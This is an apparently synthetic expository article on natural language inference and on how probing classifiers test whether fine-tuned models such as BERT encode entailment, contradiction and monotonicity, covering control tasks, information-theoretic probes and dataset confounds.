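# Probing whether fine-tuned language models encode logical relations such as entailment and contradiction

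## Logical relations, fine-tuned models and four claims about what a model has learned

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. Since 2018, a standard way to build such a system has been to take a language model already trained on large amounts of plain text, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled sentence pairs. This produces accurate models, but a high score does not show how a model arrives at its labels. Researchers have therefore looked for relations like entailment in the models' internal vectors, and have argued over what it would mean to find them there.

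The example used throughout comes from *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, for which Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built test pairs by swapping a single word in an existing sentence. The premise is "The three children are not holding plants" and the hypothesis is "The three children are not holding flowers". The correct label is entailment, since flowers are plants. If the two sentences are reversed, the label is neutral, because children without flowers might be holding ferns. Removing "not" from both sentences switches the labels, since holding flowers entails holding plants, but holding plants does not entail holding flowers. Linguists say that "not" creates a downward monotone context, which reverses entailment between words, while a plain affirmative sentence is upward monotone and preserves it.

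### Entailment, contradiction and causation

In logic, a premise entails a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premise is true. One way to define "must" is that the conclusion holds in every possible world where the premise holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* entry contrasts this with inductive support. If all swans observed so far have been white, the next one is likely to be white, but this is not guaranteed.

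Contemporary accounts usually also require entailment to be formal, meaning that the conclusion must follow from the structure of the sentences, regardless of what their non-logical words mean. The children pair does not meet this requirement, because the inference depends on knowing that flowers are plants. Philosophers call such an inference a material consequence. Adding "All flowers are plants" as a second premise would make it a formal one. In NLI, both kinds count as entailment, so any rule that gives the right label for the children pair must use a fact about words as well as a logical operation.

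In the broad sense, two sentences contradict each other when they cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) entry distinguishes contradictories, exactly one of which is true, from contraries, which may both be false. "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories. "The three children are holding flowers" is a contrary of the premise about plants, since both sentences are false if the children are holding ferns. The NLI label "contradiction" covers both contradictories and contraries.

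People who label NLI data use even looser definitions. For SNLI, a corpus of about 570,000 pairs, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers a photo's caption and asked for one alternative caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Writers for the later MultiNLI corpus were to use the description and "what you know about the world", according to the instructions reproduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). A prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines entailment as the hypothesis being "most likely true given the premise", which a logician would call inductive support. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) gives the step from "It is raining" to "You need an umbrella"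 as an example of entailment, although it is closer to practical advice than to logical inference.

*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) deliberately replaced the strict definition of contradiction with a looser one, under which two sentences contradict each other when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" therefore contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. The paper also required the two sentences to concern the same event, which Bowman and colleagues showed causes problems. A report of a boat sinking in the Pacific conflicts with a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat. But if annotators always assume a single event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. SNLI reduced the problem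 by tying both sentences to one photo.

Annotators agree on these labels fairly well. About 57,000 SNLI pairs carry five labels each, and all five agree in 58% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes the low agreement on neutral to the label covering both sentences on unrelated topics and pairs in which the hypothesis merely adds detail. So when someone reports that a model encodes entailment, the relation is usually entailment as annotators judged it, which reflects their background knowledge and their disagreements.

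Causation differs from entailment and contradiction in that it holds between events, and a cause does not logically guarantee a sentence about its effect. This research groups the three together because they all help to decide whether one statement supports another. *Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2021), which presents LogBERT, a fine-tuned model that labels statements as supporting or attacking a claim, states this connection as a set of rules. A statement supports a claim if it entails the claim and attacks it if it contradicts the claim. A statement also supports a claim if the event it reports causes the event in the claim, or if it reports an effect that the claim would explain. In one of the paper's examples, "Walmart generated record revenue" supports "Walmart's stock price will rise", although the price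 might still fall. The relations are also convenient to treat together because a BERT model can learn to estimate the probability of each from a pair of texts. Jo and colleagues call them all "logical mechanisms", a term that also covers shared sentiment and shared norms.

### From a sentence pair to an answer

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) takes both sentences as a single sequence: a special first token, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. Each token starts out as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the word or word piece, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. The smaller version of BERT then passes the sequence through 12 layers. Each layer computes a new vector of 768 numbers for every token using self-attention, which mixes in information from all the other tokens in both sentences. After a layer or two, the vector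 at "flowers" can therefore carry information about "plants" and about "not". A representation is a vector that the model computes in this way, for a token or for a whole input at a given layer.

The special first token stands for no word. Its representation, the [CLS] vector, is there to sum up the whole input, and the part of the model that produces the answer takes in only the [CLS] vector from the last layer. This part, the classification head, is small. For NLI it is a matrix W with three rows, one per label, and 768 columns. Multiplying it with the [CLS] vector C gives three scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

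p = softmax(CWᵀ)

For the children pair, a good model puts most of the probability on entailment. These probabilities are the task output.

Before fine-tuning, BERT has learned to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage follows another in a text. Fine-tuning on NLI adds the head, which has roughly 2,300 weights, and then adjusts every parameter in the model to move the probabilities towards the annotators' labels. The smaller version of BERT has about 110 million parameters. Because representations at any layer can shift, findings about the pretrained model may not hold for the fine-tuned one. This applies especially to the [CLS] vector, which Devlin and colleagues say is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning.

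To find out what such vectors contain, researchers freeze the model's weights and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from the vectors. For example, a probe might use the vector at "flowers" to predict whether the word in the hypothesis is narrower or broader than the word it replaced.

### Four claims

The phrase "the model has learned entailment" can stand for any of four claims, which commit the speaker to more and more:

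- The relation is encoded: a probe can recover it from the model's representations.
- The probe output correlates with the task output: over many inputs, the probability that the probe gives to the relation rises and falls with the probability that the model gives to an answer.
- The model uses the relation: changing the encoded relation inside the model changes the answer in the expected way.
- The model derives its answer from a rule: it computes the answer by steps that correspond to a stated rule, for all inputs the rule covers.

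The claim that a model encodes a relation is the weakest of the four. In the children pair, the relation to look for is that flowers are a kind of plant, and the test is a probing experiment on new examples with controls against memorisation. Even a good result needs careful interpretation because, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a probe, like the model, can learn something like word overlap instead of entailment.

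An encoded relation may show almost no correlation with the model's answers. For example, the test set that Geiger and colleagues built has 1,202 pairs in which "not" governs the changed word and 1,476 in which it does not, and in both groups the narrower word comes first exactly half the time. If a model labels every pair correctly and a probe recovers the word relation perfectly, the relation and the answer always match in the pairs without "not" and always differ in the pairs with it. The two groups nearly cancel out, leaving a correlation of about 0.10 over the whole set. A correlation computed by running the probe and the model on the same inputs therefore depends heavily on which inputs are included. The four claims are also not strictly ordered, because this hypothetical model could well be using a relation that hardly correlates with its answers.

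The opposite mistake, inferring use from a strong correlation, is more tempting. Suppose the test contains only pairs with "not", and the narrower word in each pair is also the rarer one. A model might have learned to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains the rarer word. Its answers would correlate strongly with the probe output even though it did not use the relation between flowers and plants.

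BERT's classification head takes only the [CLS] vector as input, so the last-layer vector at "flowers" cannot affect the label. Yet the probes that Geiger and colleagues trained recovered the word relation there too. The same information may have reached the [CLS] vector from an earlier layer, but a probe at "flowers" cannot show whether it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing.

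Only an intervention directly tests whether a model uses a relation. The researcher removes the relation from the model's representations, or replaces it with its opposite, and checks whether the answer changes. If the model uses the relation between "flowers" and "plants", then altering the representations so that "flowers" is encoded as the broader term should change the answer from "entailment" to "neutral". Such experiments have had mixed results. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews one study that used a probe to alter representations and concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, and another that deleted properties such as parts of speech and concluded that probes do not always identify such features.

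A model can also use a relation without following the rule that should govern it. Geiger and colleagues wrote the rule for their pairs as a short program that finds the relation between the two changed words, reverses it if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result. They then tested a BERT model fine-tuned only on SNLI. It labelled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" correctly, but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the errors were systematic, as they would be if the model relied on the word relation and skipped the reversal. These scores suggest that the model uses the relation but don't prove it, because they don't come from interventions. A model that skips the reversal has the fact about flowers and plants and uses it to choose the answer, but still gets the children pair wrong.

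Correct answers would not have proved derivation either, because a model that had memorised a label for each combination of word pair and negation would do well on any test that reused those word pairs. Geiger and colleagues therefore held back whole sets of words for testing, but still called success weak evidence because nothing formally ties a good score to a particular internal structure. Logicians similarly distinguish between defining consequence by the absence of counterexamples and defining it by the existence of a proof. Test scores can reveal counterexamples, but they don't show what steps a model took. To test for derivation, researchers need to use new inputs from across the rule's whole range and swap the internal states that should correspond to the rule's intermediate results. Jo and colleagues made this distinction when they reported correlations for LogBERT and added that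 the model does not necessarily derive its answers from their rules.

The range of the rule also matters, because many downward monotone contexts don't contain "not". *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) mentions quantifiers, superlatives and the "if" part of conditionals, and notes that semanticists still dispute how to classify "only" and "many". "No children are holding plants" entails "No children are holding flowers", but a model that followed the short program exactly would label the pair neutral because neither sentence contains "not".

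## How a probe is built and what its accuracy measures

Probes test the weakest of the four claims, that a model encodes a relation, and even these results are easy to misread. A probe is a trained model too, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned during its own training. It may also reflect some other difference between the examples that correlates with the relation, such as their length. Researchers have developed several controls for these problems, but they still disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

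### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a fine-tuned BERT model encodes that flowers are a kind of plant. The researcher collects many sentence pairs like the one about the children and labels each by whether the changed word in the hypothesis is narrower or broader than the word it replaces. The frozen model turns the pairs into vectors at each of its 12 layers. For each layer, the researcher trains a separate probe on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest.

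The simplest probe is linear:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the vector from the model, the matrix A has one row of weights per label, b adds one number per label, and p contains the label probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct labels. BERT's classification head applies nearly the same formula to the last [CLS] vector, so a linear probe on that vector has the same power as the head.

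A common alternative adds a hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

The formula leaves out the added constants. The function g replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot. This probe is also much larger than a linear one. If h consists of two BERT vectors joined end to end, a linear probe for two labels has about 3,000 weights, while a probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.5 million.

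*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which joins vectors in this way to test for relations between parts of a sentence. The researcher marks two spans of text. The probe pools the vectors within each span into one, joins the two results and passes them to a small classifier. It receives no vectors from tokens outside the spans. If it detects that "plants" and "flowers" are within the scope of a negation, the information about "not" must have reached their vectors through the model's self-attention.

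Chen and Gao (2021), in *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, applied edge probing to properties that symbolic inference systems need. They also added vertex probing, which classifies each token from its own vector. One vertex task is to label each word's context as upward or downward monotone. Another is to find the words responsible for a contradiction, such as "haven't beaten anybody yet" in a premise about Italy and Germany and "defeats Germany" in the hypothesis. For a relation between two whole sentences, researchers can instead give the probe the [CLS] vector.

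The choice of test items matters as much as the choice of vectors. If a test pair such as "plants" and "flowers" also appears in the training data, the probe can memorise the answer. Keeping every test word out of the training pairs prevents this but leaves another shortcut. A linear probe on two joined vectors adds up a separate score for each, so it may identify "plants" as a general word and "flowers" as a specific one without detecting any relation between them.

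### Baselines and control tasks

A word-embedding baseline helps expose this shortcut. The researcher trains the same probe on context-free word vectors, such as those a model assigns to words before its first layer, and checks how much the later layers add. Tenney and colleagues did this for ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks. One task was to name the relation between two phrases, for example cause and effect in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure". The probe reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 55.7 with context-free vectors and 77.8 with ELMo's contextual vectors. But when Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it closed more than 70% of the gap. Much of the apparent encoding of relations may therefore have been information about which words, such as "caused", were in the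 sentence.

An untrained baseline uses a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing about language from context, but it still mixes information from neighbouring words, which a probe can learn to use. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to predict parts of speech. The probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that took ELMo's plain word vectors as input. Because the two scores are so close, the 97.2% alone is not strong evidence of what ELMo had learned.

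Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from memorising words. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Since the labels follow no linguistic pattern, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

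To take an invented example, suppose a linear probe recovers the relation between "plants" and "flowers" and similar pairs with 90% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reaches 94%. For the control task, the researcher flips a coin for each word pair and uses the result as its label in every sentence. The linear probe now scores 60% and the larger one 91%, so their selectivities are 30 and 3 points. The larger probe's four-point lead on the real task could easily come from memorising word pairs. Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast on ELMo's first contextual layer:

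| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity considerably. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably raise selectivity. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe's accuracy fell slightly from 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer to 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it to predict the part of speech.

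Control tasks suit logical relations less well. They measure memorisation only if the test reuses items from training. When a researcher holds out whole sets of words, as Geiger and colleagues did, no probe can do better than chance on randomly labelled word pairs, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to properties of sentences. A premise and hypothesis usually occur together only once, so there is no recurring item to assign a random label to.

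One solution is to assign the random labels according to a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning lets a model recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 in a LLaMA model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. For NLI, a researcher could similarly give one random label to all pairs that contain the same negating word.

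In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the more basic assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task. This objection seems right, because the vectors do contain word identity, and a word's identity determines its random label. High control accuracy is thus partly a measure of how clearly the model represents words.

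### Weak probes and strong probes

Hewitt and Liang's results favour weak probes, since a powerful one may learn the task by itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a property T. It equals the entropy of T, a measure of the initial uncertainty, minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known:

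I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's cross-entropy on new examples can never fall below it on average. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If "narrower" and "broader" are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit. If a probe then has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.4 bits of information about the relation. A better probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits raises this lower bound to 0.7 bits. Researchers should therefore use the best probe available, since it gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

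The baseline is a control function, which replaces each contextual vector with a plain embedding of the same word. The gain from context is the information lost in this replacement. For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain over plain fastText embeddings was positive in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical dependencies it was positive in all of them, but never above about 12%. Some estimates were negative, although the true gain cannot be, because good probes are hard to train on limited data. According to Belinkov, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that control functions and control tasks are almost equivalent as criteria for choosing probes, despite the dispute between their inventors.

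The argument for strong probes implies that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so no information is lost. By the same argument, a network with random weights would also "contain" the entailment label of the children pair. A perfect probe with unlimited data would do equally well on every layer of every such network. Representations differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define this ease more precisely.

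Suppose the vector for an example like the children pair contains one number for the word relation, +1 if the hypothesis has the narrower word and −1 if it has the broader one, and another for negation, +1 with "not" and −1 without. The correct label is entailment when the product of the two numbers is +1 and neutral when it is −1. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe trained to predict the label assigns 50% to each answer, while a probe with a small hidden layer can label every pair correctly. Advocates of strong probes would point out that the vector determines the label, but the model has not yet combined the two facts at this layer, so the probe has to combine them. A linear probe is therefore better for testing whether a model has already computed entailment, although a strong probe will miss less of what the vector contains.

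The two camps also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that their larger probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suspected that it was combining separate cues for plurals and for names, which would make it a less faithful guide to the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so weak probes give misleading results more often. Hewitt and Liang accept that weak probes cannot detect some structure. In the task of finding the word on which another word grammatically depends, their probes with hidden layers reached 92.3% and 93.9% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the simpler one.

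In many studies, the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe makes little difference to the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy for both LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored higher, and its accuracy rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern. Chen and Gao trained both kinds of probe and compared them with word embeddings, control tasks and information gain.

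Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after each block until Bob has everything. The total cost is

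L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | vectors of block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of items in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. With three NLI labels, an uncompressed block of 100 pairs costs about 158 bits. If a probe trained on this block gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 100 pairs, they cost only 32 bits. If it has learned nothing, they cost 158 again. A relation that is easy to extract produces a short code because the probe picks it up from few examples.

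This measure can reveal differences that accuracy does not. On ELMo's plain word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, so judging by accuracy, the random labels would seem better encoded. But the code for the random labels was 302 kilobits long, compared with 173 for the real ones. The ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed used to train the probe, while their ranking by code length was stable. Voita and Titov found the same trends with a second code, whose length directly includes the complexity of the probe. The method doesn't require words to recur, so it also works for [CLS] vectors and relations between sentences. However, a short code does not show that the pattern the probe learned is the intended relation.

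### When the label coincides with the dataset

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show how serious this problem can be. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, they gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 questions for each of three types of reasoning. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems with four answer options. The inductive ones were school science questions from ARC-Challenge, also with four options. The abductive ones came from αNLI, in which the model chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Linear probes on the vector at the last input token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

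Probes trained to identify the source dataset necessarily also reached 100%, because each type of reasoning came from a single dataset. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each hidden vector from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions from the vectors and trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

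The drop does not support this conclusion, because a result close to chance was to be expected whatever the vectors contained. A regression that includes the source dataset subtracts each dataset's average vector, so the residuals from each dataset average roughly zero. The removal is only approximate here because the experiment used ridge regression, which slightly shrinks its estimates. All deductive questions come from LogiQA, so their residuals also average roughly zero, and the same holds for the other two types. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on concept erasure, proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. The rough reason is that a linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, so classes with equal means get the same output on average.

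Suppose one of the 5,120 numbers in each vector recorded the type of reasoning perfectly, with 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. The regression could predict this number from the source dataset and would leave a remainder close to zero for every question. The probe for the source dataset also dropped to about 33.5%, although the original vectors did distinguish the datasets. The experiment therefore shows that its design cannot separate format from reasoning, not that the vectors lack information about reasoning.

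Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove genuine signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work. Their remaining evidence is weak. When they kept only the two datasets with four options, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, so option count cannot fully explain it, but the datasets still differed in topic and vocabulary as well as type of reasoning. They also tried to push the model from one type of reasoning to another by adding a vector to its hidden states. Five of 20 random directions worked at least as well as the intended one (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

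Residuals can even retain the property that a regression was supposed to remove. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that predict the behaviour of molecules and materials, regressed chemical composition out of the representations. Linear probes on the residuals then recovered nothing about average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, but tree-based probes explained 68% to 95% of its variance because the regression had removed only the linear part of the composition information.

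The warning about format is still sound, and selectivity would not have caught the problem. A probe that detects which dataset a question came from would score perfectly on the real labels and badly on labels assigned to questions at random, so it would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target property.

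A better remedy is to collect data in which the property and the confound do not always occur together. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. Models tend to fail on events after their training data ends, so such a probe might only detect that a question mentions 2025. The paper adds obscure questions about earlier events, which models also get wrong. It then trains a classifier on features of the prompt, such as its length and keywords, and treats a probe as evidence about the model's internal information only to the extent that it outperforms this classifier. NLI research starts from a better position than Sahoo and colleagues did. SNLI's crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis of each type for every caption, so neither the dataset nor the premise reveals the label, though the wording of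 the hypotheses still might.

### What success and failure license

If a small probe succeeds on new items and beats the baselines, the vectors contain information that correlates with the relation, in a form that is easy to extract. *Representation in large language models* argues that the model could then use this information too. It compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt and the model to an adult, who can follow any clues the child can. The argument holds only if some later part of the model receives the vector, and no later part receives BERT's last-layer vector at "flowers".

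We learn much less from a failed probe than from a successful one, because a more powerful probe may still succeed. The relation may be present in a nonlinear form, as in the example with the two numbers, or the probe may have had too few training examples. *Representation in large language models* therefore recommends trying several families of probes and choosing the smallest successful one from each. If all of them fail, this is strong evidence that the information is missing, though further probes could still overturn it.

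*Representation in large language models* also defends probes against the objection that they may detect something other than the intended property. The objection comes from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true from false statements using the internal states of a LLaMA model. The probes did well on statements without negation, but some scored below chance on negated versions of them. They had detected something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in the negated ones. The paper replies that a successful probe still reveals correlational information, even if the vector tracks the property only through something else. Similarly, neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns on the retina, yet the brain uses their activity as information about objects.

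This defence is correct, but it supports only a modest claim. Mutual information depends on the examples used to measure it. In the earlier case, where the narrower word is always the rarer one, vectors that encode only word frequency carry full information about which word is narrower. If a researcher adds enough pairs in which the broader word is rarer, that information disappears, even though the model has not changed. A probe result therefore supports the claim that a model encodes entailment only to the extent that the probe stays accurate on pairs where cues such as word frequency suggest the wrong answer.

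## What fine-tuning adds to the encoding of logical relations

A relation that a probe recovers from a fine-tuned model may already have been encoded during pretraining. To find out what NLI training added, researchers train the same kind of probe on the pretrained model and on the fine-tuned one, then compare the probes' accuracies.

A variant of this design reuses the probe trained before fine-tuning instead of training a new one. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) used both versions to test how well BERT's vectors reveal a word's semantic class. A reused probe can fail just because fine-tuning moved the information, for example by rotating all the vectors, while a new probe fails only if the information has become hard to extract. Most of the studies below train new probes.

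### When the probed relation is the training label

Fine-tuning on NLI adjusts the final-layer [CLS] vector until the classification head, which is roughly a linear classifier, can predict the label from it. A linear probe trained to predict the same label from the same vector only has to relearn what the head has learned. If the model labels 83% of new pairs correctly, the probe should do about as well, so its accuracy shows little more than that training worked.

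Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, took 3,600 pairs of concepts, such as "wheel" and "car", from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and sorted their relations into three categories: taxonomic, part-whole and functional. A linear probe on pretrained BERT's [CLS] vector identified the category with 79% accuracy. After fine-tuning on these categories, the model's classification head reached 90%.

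Gawin also measured whether pairs from the same category had similar vectors, by correlating the distances between vectors with a table of zeros (same category) and ones (different category). Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation from 0.04 to 0.77. This is close to the maximum, because two thirds of the comparisons are between categories and even a perfect separation would give only √(3 × ⅓ × ⅔) ≈ 0.82. The high score is unsurprising, since the model was trained to separate these three categories. Before fine-tuning, other differences between the pairs, perhaps their topics, had more influence on the distances. The low initial score is therefore weak evidence that BERT lacked the relations, especially as the probe could already detect them.

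Probes are more informative when they target an ingredient of the relation, such as the fact that flowers are plants, or a relation that the training data never labelled. The ingredient and the label must still vary independently in the probe's data. If none of the test pairs contains "not", the relation between the words (narrower or broader) determines the correct NLI label, and a probe for that relation may simply detect the label.

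### Ingredients of inference before and after MultiNLI

Chen and Gao chose seven ingredients that symbolic inference systems need. In the semantic graph task, the probe identifies how two words are connected, for example that "tall" modifies "boy". Four alignment tasks involve matching words or phrases:

- Lexical: "saxophone" in the premise matches "instrument" in the hypothesis.
- Anaphora: "he" matches "customer" in a sentence about a technician and a customer.
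- Sentiment: a remark that a restaurant was terrible matches the statement that the speaker did not like it.
- Relational knowledge: a description of Dirk Nowitzki as a current NBA star matches the statement that he plays in the NBA.

The other two tasks are to label each word's monotonicity and to find the words responsible for a contradiction, called its "signature". Chen and Gao probed BERT and RoBERTa (a BERT variant trained for longer on more text) in two sizes each, as well as DeBERTa, a later relative. The table gives accuracies in per cent before any NLI training, with the best score from context-free word vectors for comparison.

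| Task | Best word vectors | BERT-base, linear probe | BERT-base, nonlinear probe | DeBERTa, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic graph | 71.3 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Contradiction signature | 42.4 | 58.5 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Lexical alignment | 60.6 | 57.4 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Anaphora alignment | 51.3 | 49.8 | 61.5 | 85.2 |
| Sentiment alignment | 51.3 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 63.0 |
| Relational knowledge | 52.2 | 62.8 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
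| Monotonicity | 51.9 | 48.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |

Both probes easily recover links between words in a sentence. For contradiction signatures, the nonlinear probe was 33 points more accurate than the linear one on BERT-base, which Chen and Gao take as support for using stronger probes. But the nonlinear probe also did better on the control task, which uses random labels. Subtracting the published selectivity from the accuracy gives control accuracies of 23.4% for the linear probe and 59.9% for the nonlinear one. This gain is larger than the gain on contradictions, so selectivity fell slightly. The nonlinear probe may have found information that the linear one could not, but some of its advantage could come from memorising words. Chen and Gao add that many of the contradictions involve simple negation or antonyms, which makes them easy to find.

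The monotonicity results are harder to interpret because accuracy and information gain point to different conclusions. DeBERTa was almost 14 points more accurate than the best word vectors, but the two BERT models and RoBERTa-large led by only about 4 to 6 points, and RoBERTa-base, at 50.1%, was less accurate than the word vectors. Yet by the study's estimate of information gain, RoBERTa-base carried 60% more information about monotonicity than the best word vectors. The selectivity scores do not resolve the conflict, since at least one is impossible. A linear probe on RoBERTa-large has a reported selectivity of 43.0 points but an accuracy of only 38.1%, which implies a negative accuracy on the control task. The data may also have lowered the probes' performance, because an automatic tool labelled the training sentences, while the test sentences came from a different dataset with gold-standard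 labels.

Chen and Gao then probed versions of the five models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, using only the three tasks on which the pretrained models had done poorly. The gains in this table are differences between the accuracies that they report for the nonlinear probes before fine-tuning and the best probes after it:

| Model | Monotonicity | Sentiment alignment | Relational knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
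| BERT-base | 58.1 to 60.9 (+2.8) | 67.1 to 79.8 (+12.7) | 70.9 to 81.4 (+10.5) |
| BERT-large | 57.4 to 60.2 (+2.8) | 67.4 to 77.6 (+10.2) | 69.0 to 80.5 (+11.5) |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.1 to 59.4 (+9.3) | 66.1 to 78.0 (+11.9) | 70.9 to 88.0 (+17.1) |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.4 to 58.0 (+2.6) | 65.7 to 76.1 (+10.4) | 70.2 to 89.7 (+19.5) |
| DeBERTa | 65.7 to 68.7 (+3.0) | 63.0 to 78.9 (+15.9) | 72.9 to 89.6 (+16.7) |

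For relational knowledge, the paper reports larger gains, up to 27.7 points, but these do not match the accuracies it gives. The reported gains and the accuracies still show the same pattern. Both alignment tasks improved by at least 10 points in every model, while monotonicity improved by about 3 points in four of the five.

Chen and Gao conclude that fine-tuning taught the models some of the missing information but not monotonicity, perhaps because MultiNLI contains too few examples of it. RoBERTa-base is an exception, gaining 9.3 points. It started well below the others and ended level with the BERT models and RoBERTa-large, so fine-tuning may have helped it catch up, or its first score may have been unusually low. The general conclusion fits Geiger and colleagues' finding that a BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI almost never reversed the word relation when a pair contained "not".

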